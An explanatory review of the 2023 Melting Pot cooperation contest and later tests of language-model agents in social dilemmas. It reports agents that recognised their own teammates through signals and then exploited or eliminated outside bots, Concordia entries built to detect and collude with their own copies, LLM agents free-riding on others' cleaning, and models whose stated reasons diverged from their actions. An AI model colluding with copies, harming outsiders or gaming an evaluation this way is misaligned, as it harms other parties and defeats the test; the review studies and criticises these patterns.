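Most studies of Melting Pot agents use different partners or scales, so their results are hard to compare. A contest at NeurIPS 2023 avoided this problem by testing every team's agents in the same scenarios with the same bots. Researchers from the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind organised it, and AIcrowd hosted it. Trivedi and colleagues count more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. Eight teams beat the best earlier results. But the winning team had written its agents' behaviour by hand, and in one game its agents identified outsiders and tried to eliminate them.

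### What the organisers wanted to measure

The organisers wanted to rank teams by cooperative intelligence, which is an agent's ability to pursue its own goals while also raising social welfare, across many environments and with many kinds of partner. They measured social welfare as the total reward of all players. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page gives two examples of cooperative intelligence: settling on an outcome that is good for the group, and punishing players who defect.

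Trivedi and colleagues wrote their measure as:

**CI(F) = ∫ R̄(F(M) | S) dP(S)**

F is a team's training method, and F(M) is the population of agents it produces for game M. R̄ is the focal per-capita return in scenario S, and the integral takes its weighted average over all the scenarios. The formula doesn't include social welfare, so it doesn't penalize a team whose agents left the bots worse off.

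The organisers also hoped to encourage skills that are more useful for cooperation than for other purposes. They warned that this is difficult, because an agent that can commit to a peaceful agreement may be able to commit to a threat in the same way. The winning entry was a later example of the difficulty, since its agents used the same kind of signal to share work in one game and to pick targets in another.

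### The four games

The contest used eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, seven-player Clean Up, sixteen-player Allelopathic Harvest and nine-player Territory: Rooms. It didn't include Stag Hunt, Pure Coordination or Coop Mining, so the results don't show whether the entries would have risked a joint hunt, matched a partner's colour or found someone to mine gold with.

Allelopathic Harvest is the berry-planting game. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) describes an earlier version with 24 players and five colours of berry. Agapiou and colleagues use three colours. Their map has 348 plants, and each episode starts with 116 red, 116 green and 116 blue. Players eat ripe berries and can change the colour of unripe ones. The chance that a berry ripens at each step depends on b, the number of plants of its colour:

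**p = 0.000005 × b**

With 116 plants of each colour, a berry takes about 1,700 steps to ripen on average, which is most of a 2,000-step episode. If all 348 plants are the same colour, a berry takes about 575 steps. The players therefore do best if they agree on one colour, but half of them prefer red and half prefer green. A berry is worth 2 to a player who prefers its colour and 1 to anyone else.

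If everyone eats the same number of berries, whatever their colour, a berry in a mixed field is worth 1.33 on average. In an all-red field, players can eat about three berries in the time it would take to get one in a mixed field. Those three are worth 6 to a player who prefers red and 3 to one who prefers green. So even players who don't get their preferred colour gain from agreeing on one, as in Bach or Stravinsky. But planting takes time away from eating, so each player is tempted to leave it to the others.

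Players can also zap one another. The first hit freezes a player for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. A second hit within 50 steps removes the player for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

In Territory: Rooms, each player starts in its own room and claims walls by painting them in its own colour. The paint dries after 25 steps, and the wall then rewards its owner at random, about once every 100 steps. Two zaps destroy a wall permanently or remove a player for the rest of the episode. When a player is removed, all its walls become free to claim. An attacker can therefore take the victim's walls and collect rewards from them until the episode ends, without risk that the victim will retaliate.

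### From public to hidden scenarios

The contest had three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Development** | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| **Practice** | 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| **Final** | All 51 held-out scenarios | 80 | 23 | 8 |

In the development phase, teams could study the code of the public scenarios and the properties of the bots, use the scenarios however they liked, and submit new agents twice a day. Nine of the public scenarios came from Clean Up, six from Prisoner's Dilemma, four from Territory and three from Allelopathic Harvest.

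The organisers kept the other 51 scenarios hidden, but for ten days teams could see how their agents scored in 12 of them and make changes. Nearly a quarter of the final test had therefore influenced some of the teams' decisions, although they didn't know what those scenarios contained. Each team then chose up to three of its existing submissions for the final, and its best result counted.

### The winning entry, game by game

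The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each game. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes these rules in enough detail to show how the team's agents behaved with strangers.

In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent goes to the nearest ripe berry. If there is none, it recolours the nearest berry that isn't red. It also zaps any green player that comes within range. The team also submitted a version that prefers green. Neither version adapts its colour to the other players. In one public scenario, four agents that prefer red join twelve bots that plant green. Agapiou and colleagues say the four agents have to accept green. Agents that keep planting red will slow everyone's harvest there.

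In Clean Up, the agents first walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners, and the others in the line eat apples for the rest of the episode. Agents that haven't reached the wall by then also become cleaners. A cleaner leaves to eat if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if it has seen enough other players in the water (two for one of the cleaners, three for the other). It returns to the river after seeing no apples for three steps.

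These rules work well with the four altruistic bots that always clean, because both cleaners soon see that they aren't needed. They should work less well with a single ordinary reciprocator, which cleans only while two others do. When the bot joins the two cleaners, one of them counts two other players in the water and leaves, and the bot then leaves too.

In Prisoner's Dilemma, the winner's agents collect red objects, which stand for defection, and take green ones only if they can't see any red. Once they have two of either colour, they look for someone to interact with. An agent that has added two red objects earns 3.96 when it meets a bot that has added five green, and the bot earns 0.93. But when two of the winner's agents meet after adding two red objects each, they earn only 1.69 each, compared with the 2.69 each they would have earned with two green.

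Territory has the most elaborate rules. Each agent begins with a fixed routine of turning and firing its paint beam. If a neighbour doesn't perform the same routine, the agent treats it as a bot. It then paints any walls it can reach that are unclaimed or belong to bots. From step 70, or earlier if a bot enters, it can also break through walls to take more territory and attack any bots it can reach. It plans a route that stays out of the bots' firing range, attacks during the pause after a bot has fired, and retreats when it is injured or its own beam is recharging.

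An agent can usually see only four of the other eight players at the start, so the team added a signal for later meetings. When two of its agents first see each other, both fire their paint beams. With only eight other players, an agent never needs to signal more than eight times, so any player that fires its paint beam more often must be a bot.

### Why recognition undermined the test

Melting Pot draws focal agents at random and doesn't tell them how many of the other players are teammates. This is meant to make designers build agents that behave sensibly towards anyone. But agents that can recognise one another can follow one policy with teammates and another with strangers, so they may cooperate well inside the group and still exploit everyone outside it.

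The signals didn't break the contest's rules, which banned direct communication but allowed communication through visible actions. The signals weren't always harmful, either. In Clean Up, the line at the wall helped agents divide the work without a fixed plan. Trivedi and colleagues describe a scenario in which focal agents used such a line to recognise one another, started cleaning so that the bots would join in, and then left to eat. They don't regard this as necessarily antisocial.

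Counting teammates also gives an agent a good idea of which test it is in. Another team, monkey_king, used rules to assign roles in Clean Up based on the number of teammates in the line. With two agents, one eats and the other cleans when needed. With three, one always cleans and two eat. With four or more, one always cleans, one cleans when needed and the rest eat.

In the public Clean Up scenarios, the bots were suspicious reciprocators when there were two focal agents, altruists or turn-takers when there were three, and free riders when there were four. An agent that counts its teammates can therefore guess how the bots will behave before watching them. The organisers varied the numbers in the hidden scenarios, which should have made the guess less reliable.

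### Learned entries and their designers' choices

The appendix also describes four other leading entries, three of which used reinforcement learning:

| Entry | Method | Behaviour in Prisoner's Dilemma | Recognition of teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marlshmallows** | Hand-written rules | Prefers to defect | Clean Up and Territory |
| **monkey_king** | Hand-written rules | Cooperates until partners defect repeatedly | Clean Up |
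| **rookie** | Learning plus hand-written strategies | Each agent is either a cooperator or a defector | Territory |
| **Tess-v1** | Learning with extra rewards | Trained to cooperate | None described |
| **MeltingTeam** | Learning with extra rewards | Trained to cooperate | None, because the team found it too hard |

These learned entries all beat the best baseline, mostly with rewards their designers had adapted to each game. In Clean Up, for example, Tess-v1 recorded which agents had cleaned during the last ten steps and rewarded them whenever anyone ate an apple, which tied cleaning to its benefit much more directly. MeltingTeam gave a smaller reward for cleaning than for eating, and trained each agent on the group's average reward.

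For Territory, MeltingTeam trained its agents in stages of increasing difficulty. One agent first learned to break walls and claim territory while the other eight players stood still. The team then trained two copies together, and finally three or four, so that they also learned to defend themselves, though the last step helped only slightly.

Hand-written rules were easier to correct than trained agents, because a designer could watch a recording, spot a mistake and change the one rule behind it without any retraining. Trivedi and colleagues think this approach worked because the games are fairly easy for a person to understand, and that trained agents might have done better in games with more complicated rules.

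Some of the learned entries were designed to be aggressive towards other players. Tess-v1's agents earned a training reward of 1 for killing another player in Territory, compared with 0.75 for capturing a wall. Rookie's designers thought that players in this game should be "extremely aggressive", and they wrote an opening routine so their agents could recognise one another. They also tried to make their agents turn blue in Allelopathic Harvest as a sign of membership, but they mixed up the codes for red and blue and discovered the error only on the last day.

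MeltingTeam believed that the ideal agent for Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate with its own group and defect against bots. The team couldn't find a way to use the images to distinguish group members from bots, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone. It found that always cooperating generally earned its agents more than always defecting. This suggests that the winner's preference for red objects probably lowered its score in that game.

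### High scores, poor results for the bots

The final ranking was not due to luck in a few episodes. The 95% confidence intervals of the leading teams hardly overlapped, and the order stayed the same when Trivedi and colleagues discarded the best and worst quarters of the results, although the gaps between teams became smaller.

However, when a team's focal agents earned high returns, the bots often earned low ones. Every team played in the same scenarios, so the bots' built-in behavior doesn't explain the difference. Trivedi and colleagues found the problem especially severe in the hand-written entries. In one recorded Territory episode, two focal agents killed the only bot and then shared the map.

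The choice of scenarios probably encouraged this. In the four public Territory scenarios, the bots either attacked other players or did nothing. An agent has good reason to fight an aggressor, and an idle bot claims no walls, so it has no income to lose. Agapiou and colleagues include a bot on another Territory map that takes a moderate area and mostly leaves its neighbours alone, and they recommend tolerating it. The contest's public scenarios had no such bot, so teams that practised on them had little reason to teach their agents tolerance.

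The top two teams also did very well in a few games and very badly in others. Their averages could still be high because scores had no upper limit. Suppose one team scores 3.0 in one game and 0.5 in each of the other three, while a second team scores 1.1 in all four. The first team wins with an average of 1.125, although the second did better in three of the four games.

The organisers drew three lessons from these results. They had not planned for hand-written agents that would exploit the difference between teammates and bots. They thought ranking teams by their results in each game would have prevented a win based on only a few games. They concluded that several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour.

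The first lesson needs qualification, because learning doesn't rule out this kind of exploitation. Rookie combined learning with signals, and MeltingTeam wanted its agents to exploit bots but couldn't get them to. Future learning agents with better perception might do so without hand-written rules.

Ranking teams game by game would have favoured more consistent entries, but it wouldn't have helped if the hidden scenarios were too similar to the public ones. The organisers suspected they were, and recommended more variety. Using several welfare measures would directly address the missing bot returns, though teams would presumably tune their agents to those measures too. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a successor contest for language-model agents, in which the organisers planned to apply these lessons.

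### The contest paper's own ability analysis

A single average doesn't show what an agent is good at. Trivedi and colleagues therefore tried a measurement layout on eight entries. This is a statistical model that estimates an agent's abilities from how its scores change with the task's demands. For each scenario, they gave the model the name of the game, whether the focal agents were residents or visitors, and whether those agents needed defence or flexibility.

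The winner's best entry had the lowest estimated ability in Prisoner's Dilemma but did well as a visitor and in scenarios that required defence or flexibility. These results fit its habit of collecting red objects and its careful fighting rules. One low-ranked entry had the highest estimated ability in Allelopathic Harvest.

To check the model, Trivedi and colleagues hid a tenth of the data, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the missing scores. They repeated this three times. Across the eight entries, the mean squared error averages 0.055 when predicting each entry's usual score and 0.026 with the measurement layout. (The paper's summary row gives 0.042 and 0.025.) XGBoost, a standard prediction method that combines many decision trees, did better at 0.013, but it was trained on all eight entries together, while each layout had only one entry's 51 scenarios.

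### How Tešić and colleagues inferred prosocial abilities

In 2025, Tešić and colleagues published a larger analysis of 26 entries from twelve teams, leaving out the games and concentrating on cooperation. The organisers had labelled each hidden scenario with up to 16 demands, such as reciprocity. The researchers removed duplicates and kept only the demands that went with lower scores, reasoning that a demand should make a task harder. This left seven: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, following conventions, coping with time pressure, being a visitor and dealing with "prosocial newcomers".

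Their model gives each entry seven abilities, θ₁ to θ₇, and a base chance, ρ. All of these lie between 0 and 1. For scenario i and demand j, it first sets:

**λᵢⱼ = θⱼ if the scenario makes demand j, and ρ if it doesn't**

It then multiplies the seven values to predict the score:

**Λᵢ = λᵢ₁ × λᵢ₂ × … × λᵢ₇**

Multiplying means that strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another. The actual scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1, vary around this prediction. The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each ability, and the scores narrow that range. At the start, every ability level is equally likely, but the base chance is more likely to be high than low.

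The winner's best entry has an estimated base chance of 0.837 and a reciprocity ability of 0.416. An entry from another team, which the study labels team 5, has 0.808 and 0.633. The formula gives these predicted scores:

| | Scenario with none of the seven demands | Scenario that demands only reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner's best entry** | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| **Entry from team 5** | 0.22 | 0.18 |

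The winner has the higher predicted score when the scenario makes none of these demands, and the lower one when it requires reciprocity. The base chance is easy to misread. Tešić and colleagues describe it as the probability of success when there are no demands, but in that case the formula raises it to the seventh power, so 0.837 becomes 0.29. Small differences in base chance therefore lead to much larger differences in predicted scores.

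Tešić and colleagues averaged scores over blocks of five episodes, which gave 16 results per scenario for most entries. They fitted the measurement layout to 80% of these results and used it to predict the rest. For most entries, it was more accurate than predicting the average score, and about as accurate as linear regression. XGBoost and tabPFN, a neural network designed for small tables of data, were slightly more accurate, but the measurement layout also estimates abilities that people can interpret.

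None of the methods predicted the scores well for several entries, so Tešić and colleagues drew conclusions only about entries for which the model explained more than a quarter of the variation. The test was also fairly easy, because they split the results without keeping each scenario's blocks together. The data used to fit the model could therefore have included most scenarios, so that it only had to predict further episodes of them. Good predictions in this test don't show that the model could predict scores in a new scenario.

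### Did the top entries win where cooperation wasn't needed?

Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances but not consistently higher prosocial abilities, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues infer that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation wasn't needed. Several learned entries showed the same pattern, so hand-written rules can't be the only cause.

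This fits what is known about the winner, but the labels are too crude to confirm it. Some demands appear in only a few scenarios, which makes the estimates uncertain. For example, the model's likely range for the winner's ability with prosocial newcomers is about 0.30 to 0.55. The entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure, perhaps because too few scenarios tested these abilities.

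The labels "time pressure", "partner choice" and "ostracism" always appear together in scenarios, and so do "teaching" and "sanctioning". An entry that seems good at coping with time pressure may instead be good at choosing partners, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

A scenario with none of the seven demands may still require some cooperation, because Tešić and colleagues dropped the demands that weren't associated with lower scores. They suggest that some of the dropped demands could also represent important abilities. An entry with a high base chance therefore did well when the seven demands were absent, but not necessarily without cooperating.

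Differences between games may matter even more. If most Territory scenarios had few of the seven labels, a team that was very good at Territory would have a high base chance for that reason alone. The finding would then partly repeat what the organisers had already noticed, that the top teams relied on strong results in a few games. Tešić and colleagues propose adding the game to the model to check for such effects, but didn't have enough data.

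## Testing language-model agents

A large language model such as GPT-4 reads and writes text, but in Melting Pot each player sees an image at every step and responds with one small movement. Researchers therefore test a language model by writing a program that connects it to the game. That program handles some tasks that other agents have to learn, so it changes what the score measures.

### From pixels to text

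*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first such programs, built for Commons Harvest. The program described each nearby object to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in a sentence with its coordinates, because the models had trouble reasoning about positions on a map drawn with symbols. The model then chose a high-level action, such as going to a position, exploring, staying put or zapping a named player, and the program converted that action into individual steps.

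Small models still need this kind of help. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, asked a model with 4 billion parameters to play Clean Up one move at a time. In one case the model faced west, the only dirt lay to the north, and it fired its cleaning beam anyway. Over five episodes it chose that beam 95.8% of the time and never once turned. Mao and Perrault then gave it a menu of actions that were possible at that moment, such as "clean dirt" at a given spot, and left the movement to a path-finding program. They also trained it by reinforcement learning. The table shows how many apples the team of seven collected per episode:

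| How the model acts | Trained? | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single moves** | No | 0 | 0 |
| **Single moves** | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| **Menu** | No | 0 | 77 |
| **Writes its own high-level actions** | Yes | 60 | 92 |
| **Menu** | Yes | 93 | 96 |

Each trained result comes from a single training run, but the zeros are clear. Without the menu, this model's inability to aim would have looked like an inability to cooperate.

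A text version of a game removes most of the perception and navigation. In the stag hunt, for example, an agent would no longer pick up hare because it misread the colours. The prompt usually also explains the rules, so an agent in Coop Mining would know from the start what gold is worth. A low score is therefore more likely to reflect a poor choice in a text version than in the original game.

But the text also gives the agent information that the image doesn't. A language model has been trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat and the tragedy of the commons. The program may record each player's actions under a fixed name, which makes it easier to reciprocate. In a sample prompt from Mosquera and colleagues, one player is named Laura and another "bot_1", so an agent could tell the strangers from its companions without watching them. Mao and Perrault's menu can depend on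 parts of the map that the agent can't see.

Mosquera and colleagues also changed the pace of the game. They let each agent finish its high-level action before the next round of decisions, instead of having everyone act at every step, and the bots made only one move for every two by an agent.

### Two early studies with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Mosquera and colleagues used GPT-4 to choose actions and GPT-3.5 for most other tasks, such as planning and reflecting on past events. They ran ten simulations of each set-up, mostly with three agents. Agents given no instructions about their character earned the most apples, followed by agents told to be selfish and then agents told to be cooperative. The cooperative agents rarely zapped anyone, even players who were stripping the trees. But they don't seem to have been more careful with the trees themselves, because the instructions made little difference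 to how often agents moved towards the last apple on a tree.

When the researchers told the agents that one of them, Pedro, was selfish, the other two aimed 86% of their attacks at him, which suggests they could punish a free rider once they knew who it was.

In another test, two agents played against two of the Open map's official bots, which harvest greedily and attack others. The bots earned more on average, but in half of the simulations at least one agent earned more than a bot. The bots attacked almost five times as often as the agents, but the agents' attacks were more than twice as likely to hit. The official scenario has five focal agents instead of two, so these results aren't Melting Pot scores.

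Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, tested a more elaborate agent in 30 official scenarios from four games. Their agent, which ran on GPT-4, wrote down guesses about its partner's strategy, such as "always defects", and used each guess to predict what the partner would bring to the next encounter. It then scored the guess:

**V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)**

V is the value of the guess, and r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Once V reached 0.7, the agent based its plans on that guess. If V starts at 0, reaching 0.7 takes four correct predictions in a row. A single mistake pushes V back below 0.7, even from its maximum of 1, so the agent can quickly drop a guess when its partner changes.

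Cross and colleagues compared this agent with simpler GPT-4 agents, including ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and with the learning algorithm OPRE. These are some of the average rewards in two-player Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | ReAct | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 78.7 | 77.3 | 102.5 |
| **Always defects** | 21.9 | 24.0 | 34.5 |
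| **One-strike grim reciprocator** | 31.6 | 29.2 | 36.3 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 52.5 | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| **Defects until punished, then tit-for-tat** | 42.1 | 30.1 | 38.7 |
| **Average of all ten scenarios** | 40.8 | 39.2 | 48.8 |

Hypothetical Minds did best with partners that reward a mixture of punishment and forgiveness. OPRE did better overall, which Cross and colleagues attribute partly to its faster collecting. The scores with partners that always defect support this explanation, since understanding such a partner helps little.

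Hypothetical Minds did worse against the grim reciprocator. Steady cooperation earns about the same from this bot as from tit-for-tat, but Hypothetical Minds earned 31.6 instead of 52.5, so it must often have set off the bot's retaliation.

In the Asymmetric kitchen of Collaborative Cooking, Hypothetical Minds earned 628 with a skilled partner, compared with 22 for OPRE. Much of that gap probably comes from the prompt, which explained a task that OPRE had failed to learn, rather than from teamwork. Comparing results across partners is more informative about teamwork. Hypothetical Minds earned 427 with an unhelpful partner, about 200 less than with a skilled one. ReAct did worse with the skilled partner (225) than with the unhelpful one (384). Cross and colleagues noticed that the simpler agents got stuck trying to add tomatoes to a pot that was already full.

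OpenAI has long since replaced the models in both studies, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

### What newer models have done

There appear to be no published tests of current language models on Melting Pot's stag hunt, colour-matching games or Coop Mining. The newest results come from Clean Up and Commons Harvest.

In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in teams of five copies of the same model. The models saw a text map of 11 by 11 cells and a description of what each available action would do, but they chose every action themselves. Each team played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. The agents could keep notes between trials but couldn't talk to each other.

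The rules of these versions are partly hidden. In the cleaning game, agents pick up tools at four kinds of station, and their last two pickups determine what their beam does. Seven of the 16 possible pairs remove or lighten some type of waste, and the rest do nothing. This gives about 58 million possible sets of rules, so agents have to experiment.

Most models learned nearly all the tool pairs they would ever know in the first two trials, but later trials often went worse. To see how widely a team shared the work, Guo and colleagues calculated an effective number of cleaners:

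**effective cleaners = 1 / Σ sᵢ²**

Here sᵢ is agent i's share of all the cleaning. Five agents who clean equally give 5, while one agent doing 60% of the work and the other four doing 10% each give 2.5. This number fell from trial to trial for nearly every model. Leaving the cleaning to fewer agents can be a sensible division of labour, and teams of Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept both their cleaning and their rewards high. Teams of GPT-6-Sol and several others cleaned less in total and earned less. One agent, whose score showed the apples it had eaten but not the cleaning that had made them grow, wrote that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting".

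No team kept the orchard alive for a whole trial in the harvesting game. Opus 5.5 teams came closest because they waited for apples to regrow, but from the third trial on, almost all their agents concluded that restraint didn't benefit them. The agents were all copies of one model, yet each expected the others to take whatever it left. The study used only three sets of hidden rules per game. It also used none of the official bots, so its results are better evidence of how models treat their own copies than of how they treat strangers.

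Mao and Perrault's agents also played only with their training companions, and they shared a team reward. Their results are still useful for judging scores. In one evaluation on Commons Harvest, training raised the team's reward only from 77 to 98 apples, but the trained team still had two or three of the six patches of trees at step 400, while the untrained team had stripped all six by about step 200.

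In an Overcooked kitchen where either cook could make soup alone, the trained pair scored well even though one cook spent 72% of its decisions waiting. In another kitchen, where neither cook could finish a soup alone, pairs trained the same way averaged 7.6 deliveries when they worked together and none when they were separated. A good team score was evidence of cooperation only in the second kitchen.

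### The Concordia contest

The successor to the 2023 contest took place at NeurIPS 2024 and replaced the grid with conversation. Players in Concordia, a simulation program, describe in ordinary language what they want to do. A "game master", which also runs on a language model, decides what happens and tells the players. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, published in December 2025, describes five substrates:

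| Substrate | What players do |
|---|---|
| **Reality Show** | Discuss strategy, then play a prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or stag hunt |
| **Pub Coordination** | Agree on a pub with friends who have different favourites, although some pubs may be closed |
| **Haggling** | Bargain over the price of fruit |
| **Labor Collective Action** | Decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep working |
| **State Formation** | Negotiate an alliance between two villages and contribute to their defence |

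Pub Coordination resembles Bach or Stravinsky. The strike has the same free-rider problem as Clean Up, because everyone benefits from higher wages, but strikers give up pay.

The contest kept the suite's resident and visitor modes. The organisers' background players included naive altruists, stubborn characters and conditional cooperators, and teams didn't know which ones their agents would meet. Every entry ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams submitted only the program around it, which handled things like memory and the questions the model had to answer before acting. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final entries.

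The organisers ranked the entries by Elo, a rating from chess that rises when a player beats others and falls when it loses. The five best then played with one another and with a simple baseline called the "rational agent". The leader of the first stage finished last in this final, below the baseline, and the fourth-placed entry won. The winner's designer had told it to look for common ground with the others while still considering its own expected profit.

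For a separate analysis, the organisers rescaled scores between the lowest and highest results theoretically possible in each scenario. This avoids relying on reference agents, which can fail in Melting Pot. The average score was 0.43, and only five entries did significantly better than the baseline. Scores dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

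Two teams tried to recognise copies of their own agent, as the 2023 winners had. One entry, Sherlock, looked for possible colluders and switched strategy depending on whether it found any. The other tried to detect clones and cooperate with them. Sherlock came 23rd in the first stage and the other entry came 20th, so recognising copies didn't bring the advantage it had in Territory.

Several participants said their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the 14 hidden ones. The organisers suspect that these agents fitted the public scenarios too closely. They also note that the small model sometimes failed to give a meaningful answer, so the results are weak evidence about the social skills of larger models.

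### What conversation changes

In Reality Show's stag hunt, players can promise to hunt stag before they choose, whereas in the grid game they have to judge a partner by what it picks up. A promise could reassure a cautious player. It would also be fairly believable with Melting Pot's payoffs, because someone who plans to hunt hare earns 2 whatever the other player does and so gains nothing by lying. In the prisoner's dilemma, a liar who persuades a partner to cooperate earns 5 instead of 1.

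Conversation helps even more in Pure Coordination. One message naming a colour could solve a problem that may take silent agents many encounters. Conversation would help less in Coop Mining, where two players who agree to mine gold still have to get the timing right.

Text games can test persuasion, bargaining and whether an agent keeps its word. Contest participants often found that an agent said one thing and did another. Grid games test whether an agent can read behaviour and act at the right moment. Their rules are exact, whereas in Concordia a language model decides what happens and how much each player earns, so its mistakes can affect the score. A language model that plays Melting Pot through a path-finding program still has to read its partners' behaviour but needs much less skill at moving.

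### Cooperation tests in 2026

Most current tests of language-model agents don't use a map. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma. When the models met only once, they defected throughout, whether or not they reasoned at length first. Defecting is a reasonable choice in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

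Tewolde and colleagues then added four arrangements that can make cooperation pay: playing repeatedly with the same partner, seeing a new partner's record, handing the decision to a mediator, and signing a contract with payments attached. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 1, and defecting against a cooperator 3. If the partner is a grim reciprocator and the game continues with probability δ after each round, cooperation pays if:

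**2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2**

Contracts and mediators worked best, but Melting Pot has neither. Cooperation fell sharply when the models' partners changed. Arena games in Melting Pot mix eight players, so a model that cooperates well in a Repeated game may do worse in Arena, although nobody seems to have tested this. The one-off results are even less informative about the stag hunt, where a selfish player may also do best by cooperating.

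*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with 50 people in 24 games, with and without messages. It separately scored each model's actions, its written reasoning and its messages to others. In the stag hunt, GPT-5.1 scored 94 for actions, 92 for reasoning and 88 for messages, while GPT-5 pro scored 93, 96 and 76. The two models would look almost the same in a game without messages, such as Melting Pot, even though GPT-5 pro was much weaker at communicating.

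The best models got better results than the human participants, but people were more consistent across the three scores. Xie and colleagues also found models that cooperated while giving opportunistic written reasons, a mismatch that can't be detected from returns alone. However, Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models tested, scored the reasoning, and a model's written reasons may not be what drives its choices.

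### Does the model just recognise the game?

A language model may do well in Prisoner's Dilemma because its training data included the standard advice. That advice is unusually helpful because several of the bots follow textbook strategies such as tit-for-tat. The training data may also have covered the test itself, since the code, the bots' behaviour and the developers' recommended replies have been online since 2022.

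One reply is that people use such knowledge too, and nobody would call it cheating. Recognising the game also doesn't tell an agent which partner it has. GPT-4 knew about the prisoner's dilemma in 2024, but it still set off the grim reciprocator. This reply is convincing if researchers want to find out how well an agent handles its partners, but less so if they want to know whether it could work out the incentives in an unfamiliar situation.

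Hiding the rules only partly stops a model from relying on what it already knows. In OpenSocialJax, the tools that clean the river change from one set of rules to the next, so a model can't remember them. But it can still recognise that somebody has to clean while others eat, and the agents discuss that dilemma openly in their notes.

A small change to the payoffs would be a more direct test. If defecting against a cooperator in Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma earned 2 instead of 5, the game would become a stag hunt with a break-even probability of 1/2. Researchers could change only that number and keep the map, the colours and the style of the prompt. An agent that reasons from the payoffs should then cooperate with a reliable partner from start to finish, while one that relies on the familiar Prisoner's Dilemma story might still try to exploit that partner. Researchers could also keep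 the payoffs and change the story. Hayler and colleagues found that rewording alone changed how some models played the coordination games in their study, so good play in one version may not carry over to another.

### Is the score due to the model or the program around it?

The same model can score well or badly depending on the program around it. Hypothetical Minds and ReAct both used GPT-4 and the same program for carrying out plans, but with the skilled cook Hypothetical Minds earned 628 and ReAct earned 225. Telling Mosquera and colleagues' agents to be cooperative lowered their rewards. Mao and Perrault's model went from 0 to 77 apples in Commons Harvest when it was given a menu, without any training.

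The model and its program can reasonably be considered one agent, just as a learning agent consists of more than its algorithm. A developer choosing an agent to deploy needs to know how well the whole agent works. But the score then measures the combination, so a failure doesn't show that the model couldn't do better with another program. Success can also depend heavily on the designers' choices. Cross and colleagues built a step into Hypothetical Minds that checks its guesses, and GPT-4 identified strategies less reliably without it.

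Researchers can separate the effect of the model from that of the program around it by changing one at a time. The Concordia contest kept the model fixed, so differences between entries came from their programs, while Guo and colleagues kept the program fixed and changed the model. Cross and colleagues made both kinds of comparison, and found that GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 with the same program. Comparing models on a single program can still favour one that happens to suit it, so it would be safer to test each model with several programs and several wordings of the prompt.

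That takes many more episodes, and language-model agents have been expensive to run. In 2024, Cross and colleagues spent about $10 and 45 minutes to run 1,000 steps of a two-player game. They ran five episodes per scenario, compared with 80 in the final of the 2023 contest.
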